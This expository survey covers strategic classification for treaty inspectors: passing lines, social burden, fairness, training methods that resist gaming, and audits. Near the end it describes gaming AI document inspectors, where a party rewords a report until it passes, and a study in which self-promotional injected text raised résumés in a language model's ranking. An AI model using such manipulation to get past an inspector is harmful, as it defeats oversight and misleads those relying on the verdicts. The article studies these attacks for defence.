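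To find the best lines, the inspector has to try every combination of candidates. With a sample of 3,500 parties, one separable cost function gives about 3,500 candidate lines to try, and three give about 43 billion combinations. The sample needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of separable functions. Any cost function on a finite set of records can be written as the minimum of enough separable ones, but a thousand records may need a million of them. The number can be much smaller if the cost is a distance and a few landmark records lie close to all the others.

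For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the best achievable accuracy to within 1/N^η, where N is the number of parties and η is any positive constant. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is NP-hard even if the cost is a metric and the inspector knows every party's true status.

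The proof turns a logic puzzle into an inspection problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three options. Some options contradict each other, and the solver must pick one from every clause without a contradiction. In the inspection problem, moving from one record to another costs either 1.5, low enough that a party will move, or 2.5, which is too high. Some of the violators stand for options in the puzzle. Each record that might be worth accepting lets in some compliant parties and two of these violators. Accepting such records is worthwhile only if they repeatedly let in the same few violators, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution.

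The result should not worry an inspector much. The required precision tightens as the population grows, so with 10,000 parties and η = 1/2 the inspector would have to come within one percentage point. The theorem does not rule out a fast method that always comes within five points, and it concerns the worst case, which real costs may never resemble.

### The review-spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people recommend places. Half of the reviews were labeled "spam". Out of 60 features, the researchers kept the 15 that best separated spam from the rest.

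Hardt and colleagues' cost function represented the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. Deleting a web link or a phone number cost 1 per standard deviation of that feature, because spammers often send messages to deliver the link or number. Gaining followers also cost 1, while adding words or capital letters cost 0.1. They describe the exact values as "rather arbitrary".

They compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that finds the best dividing line through the data as it stands. The SVM would have done very badly if the cost function had been exactly right, so they made the test harder for their own method. The simulated spammers responded to a true cost that included some squared distance, which isn't separable. The algorithm also received cost weights with random noise added, which in one set of runs turned them about 23 degrees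 away from the true ones. Even with errors this large, the algorithm beat the SVM as soon as the spammers gamed a little.

Hardt and colleagues also tried hybrids, in which the SVM's score enters the cost function as an extra feature. These were often both accurate and resistant to gaming. In the most extreme hybrid, the inspector keeps the SVM's weights and only moves its passing line. This is the simplest change for an inspector that already has a good model, and it is the change made in the worked example, where the line moves from 50 to 60.

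This is weaker evidence than the experiment in Kenya, because nobody observed a spammer responding. The simulated spammers behaved as the algorithm's underlying theory predicts, apart from errors the researchers added. Ten years later Podimata wrote that researchers in the field still had to find a concrete application where people could deploy these algorithms and compare them with other robust ones.

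### What a higher line costs compliant parties

The line at 60 works only because the quarter of compliant parties below it raise their scores to reach it, by 5 points on average, or 1.25 points averaged over all compliant parties. A party at 50.1 gives up 9.9 to gain a pass worth 10, so it hardly benefits from having complied. If reaching the line is that burdensome, a compliant state may decide not to join the agreement.

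*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls this average the social burden. It is the lowest cost of reaching a passing record for each truly compliant party, averaged over those parties. It includes the cost even for a party that would give up rather than incur it, so the measure doesn't depend on how parties actually behave.

They prove that the inspector can't avoid the trade-off between accuracy and social burden. They assume that moving to records that make compliance look more likely has a cost, that a bigger move costs more, and that looking worse costs nothing. Under that assumption, every rule is equivalent to a passing line on the likelihood of compliance. The naive line, which ignores gaming, is at 50%, so it passes parties that are more likely than not to be compliant. Any rule that is more accurate than this one after parties respond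 also has a higher social burden.

To see why, consider a line below 50%. It lets in more parties, and the extra ones are more likely to be violators than not, so accuracy can't improve. The inspector can therefore only gain by raising the line. A higher line never shortens anybody's climb, and it lengthens the climb for some compliant parties. Accuracy rises up to the Stackelberg line and falls beyond it, while the burden keeps rising. The worked example doesn't quite fit the assumption, because the likelihood of compliance jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 50, but the trade-off is the same:

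| Passing line | Violators who pass | All parties misjudged | Compliant parties who have to climb | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 16.7% | 0% | 0 |
| 52 | 27% | 13.3% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 55 | 17% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| 58 | 7% | 3.3% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 1.25 |

The theorem assumes that all rules are passing lines on the same scale. When rules weigh several features differently, a more accurate rule may not impose a greater burden. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found that social burden tended to be highest for models of intermediate accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy could also impose very different burdens, so an inspector with several good models should compare the burden each one places on compliant parties.

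### Choosing a line between the extremes

An inspector need not raise the line all the way to 60. Milli and colleagues make the same point and criticise earlier work for considering only the two ends of the range, the naive line and the Stackelberg line. In the worked example, the number of misjudged parties falls steadily as the line rises, but the burden grows with the square of the distance above 50. Moving from 50 to 51 removes a tenth of the errors and adds 0.0125 to the burden. Moving from 59 to 60 removes the same number of errors but adds about 0.24, or 19 times as much. Unless accuracy matters far more than the burden, raising the line by the last few points is not worthwhile.

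Milli and colleagues give several reasons for setting the line in between. A university may drop a standardised test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test barely improves admissions. An inspector could likewise drop a document that takes a small firm weeks to prepare and reveals little about compliance. An aid agency after a natural disaster needs to avoid wasting supplies on people who game its system, but it also shouldn't make victims struggle to qualify. If parties need time to learn how to game a rule, an inspector can start near the naive line and raise it gradually. Self-published romance authors, for example, learned to game Amazon's recommendations by swapping tips in private chat groups.

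A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side would want to change its move given what the other is doing, also supports a middle line. Michael Brückner and colleagues preferred it to the Stackelberg line, which they thought too conservative because real people don't respond perfectly. Milli and colleagues prove that the Nash lines form a range that ends at the Stackelberg line, so all the others have a lower burden. In the worked example the range begins at about 55.7. With the line there, half of the parties showing exactly 55.7 are compliant and half are violators, so the inspector gains nothing by refusing them. The inspector misjudges about 7% of all parties, and the burden is 0.41, a third of what it is at 60.

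The inspector could also count gaming itself as an error. Podimata describes a measure by Tosca Lechner and Ruth Urner that counts a mistake whenever a rule misjudges a party's honest records or a failing party could reach a passing record. By this measure, a line at 50 makes mistakes on 16.7% of parties and a line at 60 on 12.5%. The higher line is still better in the worked example, but by much less.

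### Parties that start lower or pay more

The average burden can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues study groups that are worse off because their compliant members either start with lower scores or find the same change harder to make. They prove that in both cases the gap in burden never shrinks as the line rises, so an inspector that gains accuracy by raising the line usually widens the gap.

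Milli and colleagues illustrate the first case with 301,536 credit scores from the United States, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. The researchers assumed a fixed cost per point and calculated the burden on each group for every possible line. The gap in burden grew as the line rose, and it grew faster when a point cost more. It grew faster still when they assumed that each point also cost Black borrowers more, for example because lower wages make it harder to pay off debt. The scores and repayments are real data, but the researchers assumed the costs and did not observe anyone trying to raise a score.

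In an inspection, the group that starts lower could be firms or states whose record-keeping is poor for reasons unrelated to the banned research. A state with little money for administration could comply fully and still score 52.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, examine how unequal costs affect the verdicts. Suppose half of the parties in the worked example pay 1 per point and the other half pay 2, perhaps because they lack AI tools for rewriting documents. The best line is 60 for the first half and 55 for the second. At 55, a sixth of the violators in the low-cost half pass. At 60, an eighth of the compliant parties in the high-cost half fail. Any line in between makes some of both errors. Hu and colleagues prove in general that, however an inspector weighs the two errors, its best line falls within the range set by the two groups'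 best lines, and its only mistakes there are passing low-cost violators and failing high-cost compliant parties. An inspector that weighs both errors equally would choose 60 in this example, which misjudges 3.1% of all parties, compared with 4.2% at 55.

Subsidizing the high-cost group can leave it worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, features run from 0 to 1, and the inspector starts with a line at about 0.40 that classifies everyone in the high-cost group correctly. It then offers to pay 44% of that group's costs. Because those parties can now raise their features further, the inspector's best line rises to about 0.55, which excludes some qualified members of the group. The members who still pass pay more than before, despite the subsidy. The low-cost group is also worse off, and only the inspector gains. An agency that helped poorer states prepare their records and then tightened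 its standard could have the same effect. Hu and colleagues note that an inspector can avoid this by continuing to judge parties as it did before the subsidy.

They also construct cases in which both groups and the inspector would prefer that nobody could change their records. This is an argument for relying on records that are hard to alter, such as an electricity company's bills, even if they are somewhat less informative.

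Comparing pass rates isn't enough to detect an unequal burden, because two groups of qualified people can pass at the same rate and bear very different burdens (*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, 2025). With the line at 60 in the worked example, compliant parties at 55 and at 85 all pass, but those at 55 each bear a burden of 5 and those at 85 bear none. Attempts to equalise verdicts can also fail once parties respond. Podimata reports that Andrew Estornell and colleagues found cases where a classifier designed to be fair became less fair than an ordinary one after people gamed it. This happened when the classifier equalised verdicts by refusing more of the advantaged group instead of passing more of the disadvantaged one.

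Some researchers have proposed setting a separate line for each group, but every state would then have a reason to argue that it belongs in the group with the lower line. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that any fixed threshold, even one applied to everybody, violates individual fairness, the principle that similar individuals should get similar treatment. States at 49.9 and 50.1 have almost identical records, but with the line at 60 the first fails and the second passes.

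### When a false accusation is the worse error

So far we have treated failing a compliant party and passing a violator as equally bad. In arms control, failing a compliant state means accusing it of breaking a treaty. The state might leave the agreement, its rivals might retaliate for cheating that never happened, and other governments might ignore the inspector's next report.

If the worked example's assumptions hold, the line at 60 is still right, because every compliant party between 50 and 60 climbs to the line and none fails. But some of them might not understand the rule, and others might think that an honest state shouldn't have to dress up its records. Podimata describes work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that standard strategic classification algorithms are brittle when parties don't respond exactly as the theory assumes.

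Suppose a share q of the compliant parties between 50 and 60 don't climb, and one false accusation is as bad as r missed violations. For each point the inspector adds to the line between 50 and 60, violators who make up 1/60 of all parties no longer pass, and neither do compliant parties who make up q/80. Raising the line reduces the total harm from errors only if r × q is below 4/3. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed violation, this holds only when fewer than about 13% of these compliant parties fail to climb. Above that, the inspector should leave the line at 50.

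The condition gets much stricter when violations are rare. Half of the parties in the worked example are violators, far more than we would expect under most treaties. If only one party in 20 is a violator, r × q has to be below about 0.07. If false accusations are ten times as bad as missed violations, raising the line makes sense only if fewer than 0.7% of the compliant parties near it fail to climb. Even if all of them climb, almost a quarter of all parties have to pay for changes to their records so that the inspector can catch violators who make up 1.7% of parties and would otherwise have passed.

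Unequal costs also lower the best line. In the example where half of the parties have a cost of 2 per point, the best line drops from 60 to 55 once a false accusation is more than a third worse than a missed violation.

Podimata describes algorithms by Saba Ahmadi and colleagues that pass as many qualified parties as possible while never passing an unqualified one. A treaty inspector might instead want never to refuse a compliant party, and to catch as many violators as it can within that limit. It would then have to set the line low enough that even the compliant parties that find it hardest to raise their scores still pass. If some of them might not raise their scores at all, the line has to stay at 50.

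A missed violation is sometimes worse than a false accusation, however. Marino and Lane rank the errors this way when developers check their own systems. The same could be true of a ban on dangerous AI research, if a single hidden project could do enormous harm. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false accusation and one party in 20 is a violator, the inspector should raise the line unless more than about 70% of the compliant parties near it would fail to climb to the new one.

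The inspector can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by changing what a failing score leads to. Under the treaty, a score below the line could lead to a private request for an explanation, and only a later finding would count as an accusation. An inspector that can check the facts behind a suspicious record can set a lower line, because it no longer has to stop every violator with the score alone.

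## Training a large model to expect manipulation

The passing lines so far apply only when someone knows how hard it is to raise the score by a point. An AI inspector that reads research plans and experiment logs is a neural network, and nobody writes down its scoring rule. Its designer trains it on past cases with known outcomes, gradually adjusting its weights until it makes few mistakes. To make the model resist gaming, the designer has to account for gaming during training.

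### Training on the records that parties would submit

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, selects the model with the lowest average error on a sample of past cases. In the worked example, it would set the line at 50, which misjudges one party in six once the parties respond to it.

Strategic empirical risk minimisation (SERM) measures the error on the records that parties would submit if the designer deployed the model. Given m parties with honest records xᵢ and true statuses yᵢ, the designer looks for the model f that minimises

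L(Δ_f(x₁), y₁; f) + … + L(Δ_f(xₘ), yₘ; f),

where Δ_f(x) is a party's best response to f and L is the loss. In the worked example, SERM counts the violators who would climb to 50 as mistakes, so it settles on a line at about 60.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) named the method and made it work with the tools that train neural networks. Those tools calculate, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. The calculation fails on best responses because they jump. If the line is at 50, a violator at 40.1 moves up to it and a violator at 39.9 doesn't move. A tiny change in the line leaves almost every party's verdict unchanged, so the calculation returns zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

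Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the pass-or-fail verdict with a smooth S-shaped curve, so a record just short of the line earns part of the prize. They solve the party's smoothed problem as a series of simpler problems, each with a single peak. A standard solver finds the party's best record and how that record would shift if the weights changed slightly. The calculation works like an extra layer of the network, between the honest record and the verdict.

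The method requires the score to be a weighted sum of whatever the party can change, though a network can process the facts that the party can't change without this restriction. Alternatively, the designer can assume that parties directly change the values in the network's last internal layer, since the final score is a weighted sum of those values. Levanon and Rosenfeld think that assumption is sensible when the values correspond to real properties that people can change.

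### Results on spam and failing firms

Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the Brazilian review-spam test of Hardt and colleagues. A model that ignored gaming classified 81% of honest records correctly, but only about 54% after simulated spammers responded, where guessing would get 50%. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% when the spammers' cost was almost entirely linear and fell to 50% as squared distance made up more of it, a worse result than in the original test. SERM reached about 80% once squared distance made up at least a fifth of the cost. However, SERM trained on the exact cost function the simulated spammers used, while the older algorithm had the wrong one.

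Another of their experiments is closer to inspection. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order and carries a summary forward, had up to 14 periods of data on each business and had to predict which businesses had gone bankrupt. A firm could alter only its latest figures. The network trained with SERM beat one trained without regard to gaming by roughly 15%, and with at least two periods of data it nearly matched the accuracy on honest records. An inspector could similarly limit states to altering their latest declarations by keeping its own copies of past ones.

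The designer can also add a penalty for social burden to the training objective. On credit data, Levanon and Rosenfeld found that a mild penalty reduced the burden with little or no loss of accuracy.

Podimata notes that the method has no theoretical guarantees and that, according to several researchers, a realistic decision-maker's loss often can't be made smooth once it includes the parties' responses. A state that just misses a treaty's threshold gets none of the reward, so the training solves a slightly different game from the one the state will play.

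### Networks with curved boundaries

Most neural networks don't score records by a weighted sum of anything a party controls. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, restate the party's choice in a form that doesn't require such a sum. The party looks for the lowest-cost change that passes and has a cost below 2. The search starts from the honest record and applies one penalty while the record still fails and another while the change costs too much. If the search ends at a record that breaks either condition, the party keeps its honest record.

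Nobody can calculate the true best response to a curved boundary, so the search's results can't be checked against it. But every successful change the search finds is one the party could really make, so the number of parties it gets through is a lower bound on the number that could game the model. A search that gets more parties through gives a closer estimate, and testing with a weak search makes the model look much safer than it is. On one credit dataset, an older search could change the verdict for 5% of people judged by a small network, and the new search could do so for 21%. On a dataset of bank customers, the figures were 0.4% and 12.8%.

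Geary and colleagues then train networks against their search. Changing a weight alters both the verdicts on submitted records and which records parties submit. Older methods account only for the change in verdicts. Accounting for both gave the highest accuracy on six of nine datasets, usually by a few points. On the bank customer data, for example, it reached 85.5%, against 80.8% for ordinary training. On another dataset it reached 64%, while the version that left out the effect on submissions reached 86%. The networks were small and took tables of numbers as input, and the parties were simulated.

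Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, study what any such model could achieve, however well trained. Suppose a low reading of a data centre's power draw suggests hidden meters and a high one suggests hidden training. A firm is compliant if its honest reading is between 45 and 55, and firms can shift their readings by up to 10 points. If the inspector accepts only a reading of exactly 50, every firm with an honest reading between 40 and 60 can produce it. Accepting other readings as well lets in more firms, so no rule can pass only the compliant ones.

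The same thing happens to shapes when there are two features and the cost is straight-line distance. If the model passes records inside a disc of radius r and parties can move a distance α, everyone who starts within r + α of the centre passes. A boundary's curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best, so a curvature of κ around the passing region becomes κ/(1 + ακ), which is always below 1/α. Sharp corners and fine detail therefore disappear, however many weights the network has.

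Large enough neural networks can normally approximate any boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that this is no longer true once the parties being judged respond to the rule. They construct populations that a rule could judge perfectly if nobody gamed it, but for which no rule beats giving everyone the same verdict once parties game it. However, in their simulations with two overlapping groups, the best curved rule still did much better than the best linear one, although gaming lowered the best achievable accuracy.

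### How many examples the inspector needs

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the standard measure of how much data learning requires. It is the largest number of cases that the available rules can sort in every possible way. A passing line on one score has a VC dimension of 1, because it can pass or fail any single party but cannot pass the lower-scoring of two parties while failing the higher. To come within ε of the best available rule, an inspector needs a sample roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε².

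Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, define the strategic VC dimension, which is the same count applied to the verdicts parties get after responding. For linear rules it never exceeds the ordinary VC dimension, so gaming doesn't increase the amount of data the inspector needs. In the worked example, a line at 60 passes the same parties after they respond as a line at 50 would if they were honest, so the set of possible lines is as simple as before.

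Strategic responses can raise or lower the VC dimension of a class of curved rules. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld give a class of four rules that pass separate regions. Responses enlarge the regions until they overlap, and the dimension rises from 1 to 2. In other classes it falls from infinity to 0, which makes an unlearnable problem learnable. This has limited use, because at dimension 0 each party gets the same verdict whichever rule the inspector picks. For most neural networks, the strategic VC dimension is at least as large as the ordinary one. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suspect, but have not proved, that a learnable class always stays learnable when the cost is a distance.

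Hanrui Zhang and Vincent Conitzer introduced the manipulation graph, in which each possible record is a point linked to every record that a party could turn it into. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that if no record has more than k links, gaming multiplies the VC dimension, which governs how many examples an inspector needs to learn from, by at most about log k. Suppose that a log has 100 sentences and a firm can word each one in 10 ways. Then k is 10¹⁰⁰ and its natural logarithm is about 230, so the inspector might need a few hundred times as many examples.

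These counts are better evidence that an inspector will succeed than that it will fail. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022), which counts gaming itself as an error, shows that under its measure a high VC dimension doesn't prove that the inspector needs many examples.

### When the inspector can't learn from its mistakes

An inspector that learns case by case can do much worse. Suppose one of 100 candidate rules is exactly right. Without gaming, the inspector can follow the majority of the remaining rules and discard those that turn out wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the inspector makes at most six mistakes.

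*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that this method can fail completely when parties respond. Suppose a firm can turn a plain record into any of 100 versions, and each of 100 candidate rules passes only one version, different for each rule. Any given version is rejected by 99 of the 100 rules, so the majority vote passes nothing, and a compliant firm with the plain record fails. Yet any one of the rules would have passed the firm if used alone, because the firm would have switched to the version that rule accepts. The inspector therefore can't discard any rule, and it makes the same mistake with the next firm.

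Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than k − 1 mistakes, where k is again the largest number of links, even if a perfect rule exists. For documents, k is so large that a guarantee of at most k − 1 mistakes would be useless. They also show that an inspector can avoid this limit by choosing its rule at random, provided that each party sees the chosen rule before responding.

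These results assume that the inspector knows the graph. *Learnability Gaps* shows that if it doesn't, choosing whatever did best on the sample no longer works. For linear rules and continuous features, *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that its algorithms make only finitely many mistakes. The proof assumes a known cost proportional to distance, among other things, and the paper gives examples in which the guarantees fail if any of the assumptions is dropped.

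### Compliant parties want the right verdict

Engineers already train neural networks to resist hostile inputs by assuming that an opponent will change each case in whatever way causes a mistake. Someone building an inspector might borrow that method, but it would also guard against compliant parties trying to fail inspection.

Suppose one party in 20 in the worked example is a violator, and the inspector trains against an opponent who can shift any score by 10 points in either direction. With the line at 60, this opponent would push half of the compliant parties below it. Training would therefore move the line to 40, where the opponent can't push any compliant party below it. But real compliant parties don't lower their own scores, so a line at 60 would have judged everybody correctly, while a line at 40 lets two thirds of the violators through.

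The framework of Sundaram and colleagues covers both kinds of party, and their strategic VC dimension also applies to the hostile case. A treaty might need a framework this general if a rival state could tamper with a compliant state's records.

### When the record is a document

All of this requires some account of what a party can change and how much effort each change takes, and there is no obvious measure of distance between documents to represent that effort. One could measure distance in the internal representations of the language model that reads the document, as Levanon and Rosenfeld's method allows. But a point in that space may not correspond to any document a person could write, and moving a short distance there may take a week's work.

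Being wrong about which moves are possible can do more harm than ignoring gaming. In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's simulations, parties could move only along a curve. A model that assumed they could move anywhere got 52% right, and one that assumed they didn't move at all got 89%. Learning the curve's shape from the data and then training on moves along it raised accuracy to 98%. Documents are similarly constrained, since a research plan has to remain a plausible research plan.

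*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) studies how to make machine-written text resemble human writing, but its method could also substitute for a cost function. It allows a rewrite only if scores for quality and preserved meaning both stay high, and it links two texts when they differ in a single sentence. This gives a manipulation graph for documents, in which the number of altered sentences could serve as the cost. The weak point is the meaning score. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), where language models polished claims before a verifier judged them, human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning.

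Counting the sentences a firm changes would overstate the cost of manipulation, because a language model can reword a whole report for almost nothing. A false statement costs more, by an amount that depends on how likely someone is to check it. An inspector should therefore give the same verdict to any two documents that differ only in wording. Otherwise, a firm with its own copy of the inspector can keep rewording its report until a version passes. If each rewording of a violator's report has an independent 1% chance of passing, a firm that tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding one that passes.

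Current models do not yet have such consistency. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found that self-promotional text with no new qualifications moved applicants up a language model's ranking, as long as few applicants used it and their résumés were of similar quality. The advantage collapsed when many applicants did the same, but this may not apply to states facing a fixed passing line, because they don't compete with each other as ranked applicants do. Even an unchanged document may get different verdicts. The experiment in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) called each language model 20 times per résumé to allow for variation between calls, with the randomness setting at zero.

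Parties may also ask a language model what to change. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loans and hiring, who took advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 on where to put their effort. The models didn't have access to the scoring rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response in most settings, so the theory is a fair guide to a large population that uses such tools. The theory is a worse guide to one particular state, because the advice to individuals was more varied and spread effort more evenly than the theory predicts. The features were numbers such as years of education, so the study didn't test rewriting documents.

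The inspector can also rely less on text. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares a classifier that reads posts with one that uses the account's history. When the researchers altered the bots' posts to match human habits in things like links and capital letters, the text classifier's chance of ranking a random bot above a random human fell from 84% to 79%. The history classifier's 98% could not change, because none of its features depended on the text. A bot's owner who also changed the account's behaviour might have fooled it.

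### Guarantees for an inspector that reads text

The limits on what an inspector can achieve also apply to a language model, because they depend only on which records pass. With any inspector, a violator passes if any record within its reach passes. The result that a single cutoff is enough also holds for any inspector, but it assumes separable costs, and the costs of changing documents that must agree with other records aren't separable.

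Testing also carries over to a large model if the designer only has to choose from a fixed list. Suppose the designer has 100 versions of a language-model inspector, with different instructions or passing lines. The designer takes a random sample of past cases and, for each version, has someone rewrite them to beat that version. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 cases are enough for a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the true one, regardless of how many weights the model has. But the guarantee holds only for parties that rewrite as well as the testers did, and a state with a better language model will find rewrites that the testers missed.

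There is no comparable guarantee for training a language model. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the sample-size formulas require more cases than any inspector will see. Shen and colleagues' mistake bounds cover only linear rules. Nobody has proved that SERM finds a good model when parties respond by rewriting a document, and the experiments that support SERM used numerical features and simulated parties.

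## Checking the facts behind the records

So far the inspector could only read what a party submits. Many inspectors can also check some of it, by reading the electricity meter, interviewing staff or counting the chips that a log mentions. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such audits to the game. The inspector publishes its rule and an audit plan, which gives, for each kind of record, the chance that an audit will expose a fake.

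### The price of a fake

Without audits, a fake costs only the work of changing the record. With them, the party also risks being caught. If p is the chance of detection and Δ is what a party loses when an audit catches it, the price of a fake is

cost of changing the record + p × Δ.

The loss Δ includes the pass that the party was hoping for and any penalty on top.

Suppose that in the worked example a caught party loses the pass, worth 10, and pays a fine of 20, so Δ is 30. A detection chance of 0.2 adds an expected loss of 6 to any fake. A violator will then fake less than 4 points instead of less than 10, so the inspector can lower its line from 60 to 54 without letting any violator through. A detection chance of one third adds an expected loss of 10, and faking is never worthwhile. If the inspector can only refuse the pass, Δ is 10. A detection chance of 0.2 then adds an expected loss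 of 2, so violators will fake less than 8 points. In this case, only certain detection ends faking.

The expected loss from being caught, p × Δ, doesn't depend on how hard the record is to change. This helps an inspector that reads text, because text takes almost no effort to edit. With a detection chance of one third and a loss of 30, a violator gains nothing by faking the record even if editing it takes no effort.

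The effect on compliant parties depends on what the auditors look for. If they check whether a party broke the rules, they don't penalize a compliant party for tidying its logs, and with the line at 54 all compliant parties pass. If they punish every edited record, the tenth of compliant parties that score between 50 and 54 each run a 20% risk of refusal when they edit their records to reach the line, so the inspector refuses 2% of compliant parties. The calculations below assume that auditors look for broken rules.

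Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call what a party saves by faking its "rent". It is the price of the party's best alternative minus the cost of changing the record. The alternative is to comply, or to give up the pass if complying costs more than the pass is worth. Audits stop the party from faking when

p × Δ ≥ rent.

In the earlier case, where complying costs 8 and the line is at 50, a violator at 45 has a rent of 8 − 5 = 3, and a 10% chance of detection is enough to make it comply. A violator just below the line has a rent of almost 8, so the chance has to be about 27%. If complying costs 12, a detection chance of one third still ends faking, but violators then do better to fail the inspection and keep violating than to comply.

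In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate an income figure for 0.3 or overstate assets for 0.2, and loses 2 if caught faking. When audits catch 5% of fakes, overstating assets costs 0.3, including the expected penalty, so the applicant does that. When audits catch 40%, it costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The same people with the same costs can therefore game one institution and improve for another. If an inspector sees little faking in one industry, the records there may still be easy to fake, because the auditors may be stricter.

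The model assumes that the chance of detection depends on which records a party fakes, not on how much it changes them. With linear costs, a party then fakes only the kind of record with the lowest total cost. If larger fakes are easier to spot, a party may do better to spread small changes across several records. An inspector that looks only for large discrepancies could miss these small changes.

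### Choosing the line and the audits together

In the worked example, every line between 50 and 60 can keep out all violators if the inspector pairs it with enough detection:

| Passing line | Detection chance needed with a fine of 20 | Detection chance needed with no fine | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 100% | 0 |
| 52 | 27% | 80% | 0.05 |
| 54 | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 56 | 13% | 40% | 0.45 |
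| 58 | 7% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |

The first few audits reduce the burden on compliant parties the most. Raising the detection chance from 0 to 7% lets the inspector lower the line from 60 to 58, which cuts that burden by 0.45. Raising it from 27% to 33% cuts the burden by only 0.05. Unless audits are nearly free, a line a little above 50 is better than one at 50.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the inspector can choose the scoring rule and the audit plan in two stages. The inspector first works out the rents each candidate rule creates and the best audit plan for those rents, then picks the rule with the best total result. This works because the scoring rule affects the audit problem only through the rents, so two rules that create the same rents are equally good under every audit plan. In the worked example, moving the line up by one point lowers every violator's rent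 by 1. The proof requires linear costs and a total result that is the sum of the results for each party, so it would not cover an inspector that can pass only ten firms a year.

Audits also let the inspector use records that it would otherwise have to ignore. A state's declaration that it ran no banned experiments is an extreme case, because it takes no effort to fake and the inspector can't ask for a higher score than "none". Without audits, every violator will declare "none" too. With enough audits, violators stop doing so and the declaration becomes informative. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the gain from auditing can't exceed what the inspector would learn from the fakeable records if everyone were honest. The gain comes closest to that limit when the score has a maximum, as it does here. If the score has no maximum, the inspector can often separate violators from compliant states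 by raising the passing score, and needs audits much less.

### Which parties to audit

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, take the scoring rule as given and ask whom to audit. Their example is a social-services agency that scores households partly on what they say about themselves, such as whether they have a history of drug use. Lying is free, the agency can afford a fixed number of audits, and a household that fails an audit loses the benefit and pays a fine. If the benefit is worth 1 and the fine is c, a household that would otherwise fail gains

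1 − (1 + c) × (chance of an audit)

by lying. In the worked example the fine is twice the prize, so c is 2 and the gain reaches zero at an audit chance of one third, as before.

Estornell and colleagues call a passing report suspicious if someone with the same independently known facts could have failed by telling the truth. They prove that the best plan gives every suspicious report the same chance of an audit, because liars would otherwise choose the kind of report that auditors check least. Reports that must be true get no audits. Suppose a chip supplier's records show that a firm owns too few chips for a banned training run. The inspector doesn't need to audit the firm's statement that it ran none, and can use that audit elsewhere. Identifying suspicious reports can be computationally hard, but it is easy when the inspector can quickly tell whether a failing version of the report was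 possible.

Auditing every passing record at the same rate is the best plan only when falsifying records is free. In the worked example, each added point costs a violator 1, so a record well above the line needs less auditing than one just above it. With the line at 50 and Δ at 30, the inspector can audit a record at 50 with a chance of one third, reduce that chance steadily as the score rises, and stop auditing at 60. No violator then gains by aiming for a higher score. With 100 parties, this plan takes about two audits, while the equal rate takes about 17. The plan depends on the cost of each point, so if falsifying becomes free, the inspector has to return to the equal rate and about 17 audits.

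A fixed number of audits creates another problem, because the chance of an audit falls when more parties submit suspicious records. Suppose editing is free and the inspector can audit 20 of 100 parties, half of which are violators. Two situations can persist. If no violator fakes, 50 parties claim to comply, each has a 40% chance of being audited, and faking isn't worthwhile. If every violator fakes, all 100 parties claim to comply, each has a 20% chance of being audited, and faking is worthwhile for every violator.

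*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) therefore judges an audit plan by the worst situation the parties could settle into. Applied to this example, its results imply that ruling out universal faking requires a budget that covers more than a third of the parties, or at least 34 audits. An inspector that can pay for extra audits when claims surge can avoid the problem by promising a fixed audit rate. This should be practical for a treaty with three members. Das and colleagues assume very many small parties, none of which can change the audit rate by itself.

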